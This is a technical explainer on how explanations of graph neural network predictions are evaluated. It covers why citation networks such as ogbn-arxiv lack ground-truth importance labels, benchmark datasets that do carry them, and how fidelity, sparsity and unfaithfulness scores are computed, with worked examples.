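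An annotator labeling these eight links has no good option. If the key contains three of them and an explainer marks three others, the overlap is zero, even though both sets are correct. If the key contains all eight, an explainer that marks a sufficient set of three gets a Jaccard index of only 3/8. The annotator could instead list all 56 sets of three and count the best match, as Agarwal and colleagues do in GraphXAI, but then any three of the eight links get full marks. If the paper has six more neighbors from other classes, a random choice of three of its 14 links has a 15% chance of a perfect score.

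Listing every valid answer is still the best of the three options, and it works here because the rule is known and treats all neighbors alike. But the list grows quickly. With 20 neighbors and a threshold of ten, it contains 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. In a real GNN, each neighbor contributes a different amount, so no formula could produce the list.

Funke and colleagues found that predictions on real citation networks often have more than one explanation. They ran a version of Zorro that finds one explanation, sets aside its nodes or features, and searches the rest for another. About half of the 300 papers had between two and ten separate explanations, each of which preserved the prediction in at least 85% of the runs. This held for every kind of GNN they tested.

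Explanations are "separate" if no two of them contain the same feature of the same paper. They can still share a paper if they use different words from it, so the number of separate explanations isn't the number of alternative sets of citations. But requiring explanations to be separate hides most of the redundancy. The example with eight neighbors has 56 minimal sufficient sets, but at most two of them can be separate, because three would need nine links.

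Funke and colleagues didn't test ogbn-arxiv. The computation graphs in their three citation networks contained 14 to 56 papers on average, compared with a rough estimate of 190 for a two-layer GNN on ogbn-arxiv. A larger neighborhood has more room for redundant evidence, so such evidence is probably at least as common in ogbn-arxiv.

Researchers can work around the missing labels by adding new evidence to a real graph. *BAGEL* took papers from Cora that a GNN had misclassified, linked each one to ten training papers with its correct label, and retrained the model. If the model then classified the paper correctly, the added links served as the ground-truth explanation. A retrained GCN classified 79 of 88 papers correctly. GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the added neighbors on average, compared with 32% for Integrated Gradients.

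Researchers could do the same with ogbn-arxiv, and the test has an advantage over a planted motif because the changed prediction is evidence that the model used the new links. But the resulting labels cover only artificial citations in an altered graph and apply to a retrained model, so the original citations remain unlabeled. The added links can also be redundant, since a model that has ten added neighbors with the right label may need only a few of them.

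### The features have no meaning that an annotator could mark

An importance label can also apply to a feature, but the 128 features in ogbn-arxiv don't record whether particular words appear in a paper. If they did, an annotator could at least judge whether each word points to the paper's subject.

A paper's features are averages of word vectors produced by the skip-gram version of word2vec. Skip-gram adjusts the vectors so that words that appear near each other in text get large dot products (the sum of the products of their matching numbers). Only these dot products affect how well the vectors fit the text. Rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers in each position but leaves every dot product the same, so the rotated vectors fit equally well. With two numbers per word, for example, a quarter turn changes (1, 0) into (0, 1). The value of a paper's 17th feature therefore depends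 on which of these equally good rotations the training happened to produce.

Averaging makes this worse, because you can't tell from the average which words went into it. If one word has the value 0.9 in some position and another has 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as for two words that each have 0.5.

The titles and abstracts are available, so annotators could mark words instead, but their marks would be hard to compare with an explainer's output. The features are an average of word vectors, so each word in a 150-word text contributes 1/150 of its vector to all 128 features. A mask that selects 32 of those features therefore doesn't correspond to any selection of words. Comparing the two would require putting the averaging step inside the model and using an explainer that scores words, which is a different task from the one most GNN explainers perform. Features from a language model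 don't solve the problem, because their individual numbers have no meaning either.

*BAGEL* sensibly recommends leaving such features out and evaluating only explanations that consist of nodes or edges. So the problem rules out labels for features but not for citations.

### How many judgments annotators would have to make

The work of labeling citations depends on how many steps away the model can reach. The table counts one judgment per neighboring paper, using the average of 13.7 neighbors and rough estimates of 190 papers within two steps and 2,400 within three. The second column covers the roughly 47,000 test papers, and the third covers a sample of 300, the number Funke and colleagues used for each dataset.

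| Papers to judge | All test papers | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbors | 650,000 | 4,100 |
| Everything within two steps | 9 million | 57,000 |
| Everything within three steps | 114 million | 720,000 |

At one minute per judgment, labeling the direct neighbors of every test paper would take one person about 10,800 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Extending the labels to two steps would take about 75 years. Judging a citation two steps away would likely take longer than a minute, because its relevance depends on the paper in between. The annotators would need to know computer science well enough to tell 40 subject areas apart, and several people would have to judge each citation to check that they agree.

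One expert could judge the direct neighbors of a sample of 300 papers in about 70 hours, which is an ordinary amount of work for an annotation project. If labor were the only obstacle, ogbn-arxiv would probably have importance labels by now.

Scores against human labels would measure plausibility, because annotators would mark the citations that reveal a paper's subject to them, not the ones the GNN relied on. *BAGEL* adds that a low score is hard to interpret. The model might have used evidence that people wouldn't, or the explainer might have described the model badly.

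Rong and colleagues faced this problem when they presented examples of their explainer's output on ogbn-arxiv, where they note that "no ground truth pattern is available." Instead, they observe that their explainer scored a paper's direct neighbors higher than papers farther away, and that this fits the intuition that papers that cite each other share a subject. They take this as a sign that the explainer works.

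An explainer's higher scores for nearby papers are weak evidence that its explanations are correct. In a GNN that averages over neighbors, a direct neighbor's features usually have more influence than those of a paper two steps away, because each round of averaging dilutes the features. An explainer that scored papers by distance, without using the model, would produce the same pattern.

### Searching every subset by computer

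A researcher with the trained GNN could, however, generate the labels with a program that deletes every possible combination of citations, runs the model each time and records the results. These labels would describe the model itself, including its errors, rather than human opinions about good reasons. Paper T's graph has four links, so the program would need 16 runs.

The number of runs doubles with each added link, so a paper with 50 direct neighbors would need about $10^{15}$ runs for those links alone. By the rough estimate, a two-layer GNN can draw on about 190 neighboring papers, which have $2^{190}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{57}$, combinations. At a billion runs per second, testing them all would take around $5 \times 10^{40}$ years for a single prediction.

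Rong and colleagues define a score that would require such a search. If $N$ is the set of neighbors that can affect a prediction and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the neighbors in $S$ remain, the removal-based attribution of neighbor $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{2^{|N|-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; j \in S} \left[ f(S) - f(N \setminus S) \right]$$

The formula goes through every set that contains $j$ and compares the output for that set with the output for the remaining neighbors. A high average means the model tends to score its original prediction higher on the side that contains $j$. Because the exact sum takes too much computation, Rong and colleagues estimate it from random subsets and train a second network to predict the result.

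Other methods also take shortcuts. Funke and colleagues state that finding the best explanation by Zorro's standard is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so Zorro adds whichever candidate looks best at each step. SubgraphX explores only some of the possible subgraphs, but it still took an average of 4,895 seconds per node on Funke and colleagues' small synthetic graph, compared with 0.3 seconds for GNNExplainer, so they couldn't run it on the real networks. Li and colleagues also conclude that SubgraphX is unsuitable for large graphs because its search tree grows exponentially.

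A partial search might come close to the right answer, but nobody could check how close without the full search. The partial search would also be an explainer itself. For example, using SubgraphX to produce the labels for testing GNNExplainer would measure how well the two explainers agree, and both could be wrong.

Even with faster computers, we would still have to decide what deleting a link means. In the example of paper T, it meant averaging over the remaining neighbors. Deleting the link to B this way raised T's final number from 0.55 to 0.625, so the link counted against the machine-learning label. With the same model and graph, we could instead keep B's place in the average but set its message to zero. T's number then falls to 0.356, below the cutoff of 0.5, and the link to B seems essential for the label.

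The program also needs a definition of "important". The example with eight neighbors is small enough to search completely, and there is no doubt about how the model works. The answer still depends on the definition:

| An important link is one that... | Result for the eight links |
|---|---|
| changes the prediction when deleted alone | None of them |
| belongs to every minimal sufficient set | None of them |
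| belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set | All of them |
| belongs to the smallest sufficient set | Any three, with 56 equally good choices |
| has a positive removal-based attribution | All of them, with a score of 21/128 each |

Each definition is reasonable, but an explainer designed for one would score badly against an answer key based on another. For instance, GNNExplainer looks for a small set of links that preserves the prediction, so it might mark only three of the eight links. Under the third and fifth definitions, the other five would count as misses.

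A completed search would get its labels the way fidelity gets its scores, by altering the graph and observing the model's output. The main difference is that fidelity tests only the links an explainer has marked, so it needs a few model runs per prediction instead of $2^{190}$.

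## Real datasets that do carry importance labels

Some real graphs have importance labels. Researchers have taken them from chemists' knowledge of toxic molecules, simulations of power failures, and people who marked the important words in film reviews. These sources differ in coverage and reliability, and a citation network has no full equivalent of any of them.

### Toxic groups in molecules

In a molecular graph, atoms are nodes and chemical bonds are edges. In the best-known molecular task, a GNN predicts whether a compound is mutagenic, meaning it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The class labels come from experiments. Papers use the name MUTAG for two such datasets, one with 188 compounds and one with 4,337. The larger one is also called Mutagenicity.

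The importance labels come from chemistry. Certain groups of atoms, such as the nitro group (NO₂) and the amino group (NH₂), often make a molecule mutagenic when they are attached to a carbon ring. For *OrphicX* (2022), Lin, Lan and colleagues asked an expert in biochemical engineering to label these patterns in the larger dataset, along with rings that carry an azo group (N=N). Of the 933 molecules that contain one of the patterns, 739 are mutagenic. Lin and colleagues conclude that the patterns are good enough to serve as ground truth.

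But only 739 of the 933 molecules (79%) are mutagenic. The other 194 also contain a pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't determine the class. The 933 molecules also make up just 22% of the dataset, and the expert's labels offer no explanation for mutagenic molecules outside this group.

Agarwal and colleagues left out the exceptions. The version of the dataset in their GraphXAI library keeps only molecules whose class matches the presence or absence of five toxic groups. This makes the labels agree with the chemistry, but leaves only 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that even then nobody can be certain of the ground truth, because the outcome of an experiment may depend on subtler factors than a nitro group. For other datasets, there is no such knowledge to draw on. Lin and colleagues could not obtain importance labels for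 NCI1, a collection of 4,110 compounds screened in laboratories for activity against cancer cells.

Their results also suggest that an explainer can describe the model fairly well and still disagree with the expert. Subgraphs from Gem, an earlier explainer by some of the same researchers, preserved the GNN's prediction more often than those from GNNExplainer or PGExplainer at every size tested. Yet they matched the expert's labels poorly. Lin and colleagues suspect that Gem breaks up the patterns that chemists recognize, even though its subgraphs reflect what the GNN has learned.

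### Real molecules with invented questions

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of experiments by keeping the real molecules and making up the question. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). Agarwal and colleagues include three of their tasks in GraphXAI:

| Task | Molecules | A molecule is positive if it contains | Importance labels |
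|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 12,000 | a benzene ring | the atoms of the ring |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 8,671 | a fluoride and a carbonyl group (C=O) | both groups |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 1,125 | an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group | both groups |

Another task is to predict a number instead of a class. Its importance labels come from the Crippen model, a formula that estimates how a compound divides between water and octanol by summing a contribution from each atom. The labels are valid only if the GNN predicts that quantity. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) describes a case where the data contained measured solubility but the importance labels still came from the Crippen formula, and suggests predicting the quantity the formula estimates instead.

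A rule makes the class certain, but it may leave several valid explanations. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) notes that choosing a single correct labeling is hard when a fragment occurs more than once in a molecule. If a molecule has two benzene rings, either one is enough to make it positive, so GraphXAI counts each ring as a separate explanation.

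B-XAIC, the benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, applies the same approach to 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. Its seven tasks are yes-or-no questions about a molecule. Three are whether it contains boron, phosphorus or any halogen. Two are whether it contains indole, a structure of two fused rings, or any of the 480 structures on the PAINS list, which tend to produce false positives in drug screening. The last two are whether it has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms. A program can check all of these rules and mark the atoms and bonds involved.

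The benchmark also includes molecules without the target pattern. In the boron task, 97.8% of molecules contain no boron, so no atom in them should score higher than the others. An explainer passes the test on such a molecule if none of its scores is an outlier. Gradient-based explainers were good at finding patterns, with average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.87 for atoms, but most passed only about half the time or less when there was no pattern. PGMExplainer passed 98% of the time and had an AUC of 0.76 on molecules with a pattern.

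Proszewska and colleagues also tested whether their GNN had learned the rules, which few studies with importance labels do. They replaced the important atoms with carbon, kept the original class labels, and measured the GNN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. They left the two ring tasks out of this test.

| Task | F1 on the original molecules | F1 after the replacement |
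|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogens | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

This is strong evidence for the three single-atom tasks, where the marked atoms are the whole pattern. It is weaker for indole, whose rings consist of eight carbons and one nitrogen. Replacing atoms with carbon changes only the nitrogen, so the result shows that the GNN relies on the nitrogen but not that it uses the carbons. For PAINS, the GNN still recognized many of the altered molecules, perhaps by the arrangement of their bonds or by atoms outside the pattern. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee that the model relies only on the intended structure.

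### Simulated power failures

*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara et al., 2024) provides importance labels for electrical grids. The nodes are the points where power enters or leaves the grid, and the edges are transmission lines and transformers. Each graph shows a grid under a particular load, with one or more failed edges removed. A physics-based simulator called Cascades calculates which other edges fail as a result and how much demand goes unmet. The GNN must predict the outcome from the grid's state before the failure spreads.

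If other branches fail and some demand goes unmet, those branches are the ground-truth explanation. Such cases are rare:

| Grid | Simulated cases | Share with importance labels | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE24 | 21,500 | 15.8% | 3,400 |
| UK | 64,000 | 3.5% | 2,240 |
| IEEE39 | 28,000 | 0.55% | 150 |
| IEEE118 | 122,500 | just over 0.1% | at least 120 |

Demand can also go unmet without further failures, and these cases have no importance labels. On the IEEE39 grid, they outnumber the labeled cases by about 15 to 1.

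Varbella and colleagues call PowerGraph the first real-world GNN dataset with empirical explanations. Its grids resemble real ones, but the failures are simulated because real cascades are too rare to provide enough data. The labels are exact within the simulation, since the simulator, Cascades, records every branch that fails, but they are only as reliable as the simulator.

A GNN trained on these cases doesn't have to repeat the simulator's calculation. It receives the power flows and the capacity of each line, and it might predict unmet demand because the whole grid is heavily loaded, without computing which branches will fail. This is evidently why Varbella and colleagues score explainers both on agreement with the failed branches and on faithfulness to the model's prediction.

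### Film reviews and human rationales

*BAGEL* includes a dataset of 2,000 film reviews in which human annotators had marked the passages that showed each reviewer's opinion. These passages serve as the importance labels, and the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. *BAGEL* removes common words such as "the", then turns each review into a graph by making each remaining word a node and linking words that appear within three words of each other. The graphs have about 500 nodes on average, and the annotators' passages contain 165 words on average.

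The benchmark compares an explainer's scores with these passages using AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). AUPRC is 1 if every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one, and random scores would give roughly 0.33, the share of words the annotators marked. *BAGEL* calls the result plausibility and argues against calling it accuracy.

The same benchmark measures how much the GNN's probability for its predicted class falls when the explainer's top words are removed, and when only those words are kept. A large drop in the first test and a small drop in the second suggest that the model relied on the words. These are the results for three explainers on a GCN:

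| Explainer | Agreement with annotators (AUPRC) | Drop without the top words | Drop with only the top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| CAM | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradients | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

CAM agreed with the annotators better than plain gradients did, but removing the words it ranked highest barely changed the GCN's output. GradCAM did well on all three measures, so a plausible explanation can also be faithful, but we can't determine from the annotators' labels when it is.

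### What a citation network lacks

The molecular tasks have a rule, or at least a chemical regularity, that connects part of the graph to the class, and ogbn-arxiv does not. Someone could invent a rule, for instance by labeling a paper positive if it cites at least one paper on operating systems. A program could then mark the relevant citations, as in the benzene task. But this would replace the original task of predicting which of 40 subject areas a paper belongs to, and those subject labels would still have no ground-truth explanations.

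An engineer can simulate a power failure again with a different line down and see what changes. No such simulator exists for ogbn-arxiv, so nobody can test whether removing one citation would have changed an author's choice of subject area.

Human annotators are the nearest equivalent, but marking citations takes expertise that marking film reviews doesn't. Annotators and explainers can also both mark individual words in a review, whereas an explainer can't pick out words in ogbn-arxiv because each paper's features are an average of its word embeddings.

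### Models with hand-set weights

A trained GNN may not follow even a perfect rule, as the planted motifs showed. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) therefore set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand instead of training them, so that each one detects a particular chemical pattern. *WOMBAT* criticizes B-XAIC for using trained models that may have learned a shortcut, although two of the three B-XAIC authors worked on both benchmarks.

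The 14 models made no errors on millions of real molecules, including, for each model, more than five million that lack its pattern. Since the researchers know which atoms and bonds each model uses, they can attribute a wrong explanation to the explainer.

Matuszek and colleagues made two versions of each model, which differ only in how the last step combines the signals from all the atoms into one answer. Integrated Gradients ranked all the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 models in one version, but for only one in the other. Both versions classify the molecules perfectly, so the explainer's success depended on how the model did the calculation. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. The team doesn't claim that explainers would fail in the same way on trained GNNs.

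A researcher could also set a GNN's weights by hand for ogbn-arxiv, so that it follows a simple rule about a paper's neighbors. That would be a useful test of how well explainers handle large citation neighborhoods. But the importance labels would apply only to the handmade model, not to the trained GNNs that predict subject areas on ogbn-arxiv.

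## How fidelity is computed

To compute fidelity, researchers use the explainer's ranking to choose which edges, nodes or features of the graph to alter, then run the trained GNN again. The rest of the calculation comes from the model.

### The procedure

1. Run the trained model on a node's full computation graph. Record the class it predicts and the probability it gives that class. The model's weights stay fixed from here on, and the later steps track this same class even if another one overtakes it.
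2. Rank the edges by the explainer's scores and select the top ones, for instance the top 25%. (Nodes and features work the same way.)
3. Delete the selected edges and run the model on what is left.
4. Go back to the full graph, delete everything except the selected edges, and run the model a third time.
5. Subtract each new probability from the original one.
6. Average the differences over many nodes, then repeat steps 2 to 5 with larger and smaller selections.

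For 300 papers and five selection sizes, this takes 3,300 runs: one original run per paper, plus two for each paper at each size.

Step 2 turns the explainer's scores into a yes or no for each edge. *GraphFramEx* also tests the scores without this conversion, so an edge weighted 0.6 stays in the graph at 60% strength. Steps 3 and 4 depend on what "delete" means, as the link between papers T and B showed.

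### Fid+, Fid− and sparsity

Let $G_i$ be the computation graph of node $i$, $S_i$ the explanation subgraph, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ what remains without it. The model predicts class $c_i$ on the full graph, and $f(\cdot)_{c_i}$ is the probability it gives that class. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey*, define two scores over $N$ predictions:

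$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{c_i}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_-^{\mathrm{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(S_i)_{c_i}\right]$$

Fid+ is the average drop in the model's predicted probability when the explanation is removed from the input. A high value suggests that the prediction depended on the explanation. Fid− is the average drop when only the explanation is kept, and a low value suggests that the explanation was enough to produce the prediction.

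The accuracy versions ignore probabilities and count how often the predicted class changes. If $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ is the class the model predicts for a given input, then

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) = c_i]\right), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-^{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(S_i) = c_i]\right)$$

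A Fid+ of 0.21 therefore means either that the model's confidence fell by 21 percentage points on average (the probability version) or that 21% of its predictions changed (the accuracy version).

Both versions can use a node's true class in place of the predicted one. *GraphFramEx* calls this the "phenomenon" focus, as opposed to the "model" focus. The two differ when the model is wrong. Suppose a GNN classifies a database paper as machine learning, then as artificial intelligence when the explanation is removed. The model focus counts this as a change, but the phenomenon focus doesn't, because both predictions are wrong. The model focus is the right choice for explaining what the model relied on, especially on ogbn-arxiv, where errors are common.

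The third quantity is sparsity, the share of the computation graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

The vertical bars count edges, nodes or features, depending on what the explainer selects.

### One prediction worked through

Suppose a GNN gives a node's predicted class a probability of 0.82, and the node's computation graph has 12 edges. An explainer selects three of them. The probability falls to 0.61 when those three edges are removed, and to 0.77 when only those three are kept.

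| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (probability) | 0.82 − 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Fid− (probability) | 0.82 − 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Sparsity | 1 − 3/12 | 0.75 |

The explanation contains a quarter of the edges and preserves nearly all of the model's confidence, so it looks close to sufficient. It looks less necessary, because the model is still fairly confident when those edges are removed.

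*GraphFramEx* combines the two scores into one, the characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, the example gives $2 / (1/0.21 + 1/0.95)$, or about 0.34, while the ordinary average of 0.21 and 0.95 is 0.58. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so an excellent Fid− can't make up for a poor Fid+. The score also depends a good deal on the weights. Someone who cares mostly about sufficiency and sets $w_+$ to 0.2 and $w_-$ to 0.8 would report 0.56 for the same explanation.

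The probability form of Fid+ can't exceed the original probability, which is 0.82 here. If a less confident GNN had given its predicted class only 0.30, as can easily happen with 40 classes, Fid+ could be at most 0.30. The probability scores are therefore suited to comparing several explainers on one model. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) counts class changes instead when comparing different models, because their output scales differ.

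#### Negative values

Fid− is negative when the model gives its predicted class a higher probability from the explanation alone than from the full graph. This happens for paper T in the small citation graph if we treat its final number as a probability. The number rises from 0.55 to 0.625 when only the edges T–A and A–C are kept, so Fid− is −0.075.

Yuan and colleagues report negative averages for SubgraphX on five of six datasets at a sparsity of 0.7, down to −0.11 on a set of tweets. Under their rule that lower is better, −0.11 beats −0.01, but −0.01 is better if the goal is to reproduce the model's output. *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of each difference, so a rise in confidence counts as a deviation just as a fall does. This also prevents a rise of 0.1 on one graph from canceling a fall of 0.1 on another.

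### When the predicted class never changes

The probabilities 0.61 and 0.77 are both above 0.5, so the model still predicts the same class in both altered runs, and the accuracy versions of Fid+ and Fid− are both zero. Zero is the best possible value for Fid− but the worst for Fid+, and the characterization score falls from 0.34 to 0.

Together, these zeros mean that the model predicts the same class whether it has only the three selected edges or only the other nine, so the evidence is redundant and neither group is necessary. The three edges still mattered, since the model's confidence fell by 0.21 without them, but the accuracy version of Fid+ doesn't measure that drop.

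Redundancy strongly affects Fid+. For the paper with eight neighbors of class $c$, any three of which are enough to keep the prediction, Fid+ is 0 for explanations with up to five of the neighbors and 1 for those with six or more. An explainer that finds the smallest sufficient set, which many people would call the best explanation, therefore gets the lowest possible score for necessity. The probability version of Fid+ is more sensitive, but it would also stay near zero if the model were just as confident with five neighbors as with eight.

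*GraphFramEx* compared twelve explainers on ten real graph datasets, with at most ten edges per explanation. Most explainers had a Fid− close to zero, but only three reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings tested: plain gradients, deleting one edge at a time, and a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from the node being explained.

Redundant edges are one likely reason, and node features are another. When researchers delete only edges, a node keeps its own features. For many papers in ogbn-arxiv, these may be enough for a GNN to predict the same class with no edges at all, in which case any selection of edges would look sufficient.

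### Why sparsity has to be equal

The easiest way to get a perfect Fid− is to select the whole graph as the explanation. The model then receives its original input and gives its original output, so Fid− is exactly zero. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show that a selection can preserve the prediction without explaining it.

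Fid+ doesn't prevent this. Suppose the GNN in the worked example gives its predicted class a probability of 0.35 when all 12 edges are removed, and a six-edge explanation has a Fid+ of 0.34 and a Fid− of 0.02. The table uses the probability versions.

| Edges selected | Sparsity | Fid+ | Fid− | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
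| 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.64 |

Selecting the whole graph as the explanation gives the best score on every measure except sparsity. Fid+ and Fid− don't always improve steadily as the selection grows, because some edges count against the predicted class, but larger selections generally score better. An explainer that returns six edges can therefore outscore one that returns three without ranking the edges any better.

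This also happens with real explainers. Funke and colleagues measured how often the predicted class stayed the same when they set everything outside the explanation to zero. On Cora with a GCN, it stayed the same for 89% of papers with GNNExplainer's explanations. But the entropy of GNNExplainer's feature weights was 7.27, which is what equal weights on all 1,433 of Cora's features would give, so it had barely selected among them. Zorro's explanations preserved every prediction and typically used about 15 features.

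At the other extreme, an empty explanation can still preserve some predictions, because a model has to predict some class even when every feature is zero, and for some papers this is the class it predicted originally. In the same test, the empty explanation preserved 22% of the GCN's predictions on Cora and 36% on PubMed. Plain gradients preserved 26% on Cora, only 4 percentage points more than selecting nothing.

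Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers only at the same sparsity, for example by selecting a fixed percentage of the edges for each. They also include a random selection of the same size as a reference. On Graph-SST2, a set of sentences turned into graphs, these were the results at a sparsity of 0.7:

| Method | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
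| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | −0.03 |

Without the random row, a reader couldn't tell that GNNExplainer's Fid+ is about what chance would produce.

When neighborhoods vary widely in size, keeping a fixed percentage of edges can produce explanations too large for a person to take in. At a sparsity of 0.75, a node with 12 edges gets a three-edge explanation, but a node with 200 edges gets 50. *GraphFramEx* selects the top ten edges whatever the size of the graph. But ten edges are 5% of the larger neighborhood and 83% of the smaller one, where they are much more likely to preserve the prediction. Neither rule works well for every node, so it helps to report scores at several sizes.

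Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their framework because they argue that short explanations score well on it even if they omit something important. This is a fair objection to using sparsity as a measure of quality, but not to holding it constant. For datasets without ground-truth explanations, they choose the selection threshold that maximizes the sum of sufficiency and necessity. The explanations for two models can then differ in size, which may account for part of the gap between the models' scores.

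### Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency

Tan and colleagues borrow two terms from the theory of causal inference. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of explanations that preserve the predicted class on their own. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose removal changes it. They combine the two into

$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{PN} \cdot \mathrm{PS}}{\mathrm{PN} + \mathrm{PS}}$$

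PN is the accuracy version of Fid+, PS is 1 minus the accuracy version of Fid−, and $F_{NS}$ is the characterization score with equal weights. The new terms are easier to interpret because each is a percentage of explanations and higher is always better.

On CiteSeer, a network of 3,312 papers, GNNExplainer's five-edge explanations had a PS of 90% and a PN of 67%. CF², an explainer that Tan and colleagues designed to satisfy both conditions, reached 95% and 71% with about three edges on average. Its explanations were smaller, so size doesn't account for its lead. A PN of around 70% is high for so few edges, probably because papers in CiteSeer have only about three neighbors on average. Papers in ogbn-arxiv average 13.7, so deleting five edges would leave most of the neighborhood intact.

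Tan and colleagues also tested explanations made of features. They report an $F_{NS}$ of 72.8% for GNNExplainer and 83.6% for CF². However, GNNExplainer's reported PN and PS are 71.6% and 99.5%, which give an $F_{NS}$ of 83.3% by the formula. If the PN and PS values are right, the two explainers were practically tied.

### RDT-fidelity

Step 4 of the procedure removes the rest of the input, but it could instead replace it with many other values. Funke and colleagues show why this choice matters with a toy model that adds up the features of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the sum is at least zero. If every feature is set to zero, the sum is zero and the model predicts class 1, so the empty explanation passes the test for any node in class 1. If one of the features is set to −1 instead, the sum is negative and the empty explanation fails.

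Their alternative, RDT-fidelity, is the score that Zorro tries to maximize. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a signal can be compressed before the receiver can no longer reconstruct it. If $X$ is the original feature matrix, $M$ is a mask with a 1 for each selected value, and $Z$ contains random values, the altered input and the score are

$$Y_S = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M), \qquad \mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathbb{1}[\Phi(Y_S) = \Phi(X)]\right]$$

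The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, and $\Phi$ is the class the GNN predicts. The score is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when everything outside the explanation is randomized. Zorro estimates this probability from 100 random runs for each selection it tests.

This is a stricter test than setting the rest to zero. GNNExplainer's score on Cora falls from 89% to 71%, and the empty explanation's score falls from 22% to 15%. However, RDT-fidelity measures only sufficiency, and it alters features but not edges. To score explainers that mark edges, Funke and colleagues have to split each edge's weight between the two papers it connects, so the score doesn't directly test whether the model used a particular citation.

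Proszewska and Siddharth instead sample subgraphs. To test sufficiency, they sample subgraphs that contain the explanation and some of the remaining graph, and check whether the predicted class stays the same. To test necessity, they sample subgraphs that lack the explanation and check whether the class changes. They hope that these partial graphs will resemble the model's training data more than a bare explanation does.

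### Unfaithfulness

Fid− uses the probability of only one class. Two other scores, both called unfaithfulness, compare the model's whole output. Both require running the model on the explanation alone, and a higher value is worse.

The first is by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, in *Probing GNN Explainers*. They make a set $\mathcal{K}$ that contains node $u$ and slightly altered copies of it, with tiny changes to its features or a few rewired edges. They then apply the explanation $E_u$, which the explainer produced for the original node, to every copy:

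$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \left\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $t$ zeroes out whatever the explanation doesn't mark, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two lists of class probabilities. Averaging over copies also checks whether the explanation still reproduces the output after a negligible change to the input, which Fid− doesn't check. An explanation that works only for the exact input probably fit it by luck.

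The second score is the one that Agarwal and colleagues used in their GraphXAI experiments. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c} p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}, \qquad \mathrm{Unfaithfulness} = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The distribution $p$ is the model's original output, and $q$ is its output on the explanation alone. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the exponential maps it to a range from 0 to 1. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) applies the same formula to classifying whole graphs.

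Suppose the GNN in the worked example chooses among three classes, and its original output is 0.82, 0.10 and 0.08. Here are two possible outputs on the explanation alone:

| Output on the explanation alone | Fid− | Distance | KL-based unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77, 0.125, 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.77, 0.05, 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.054 |

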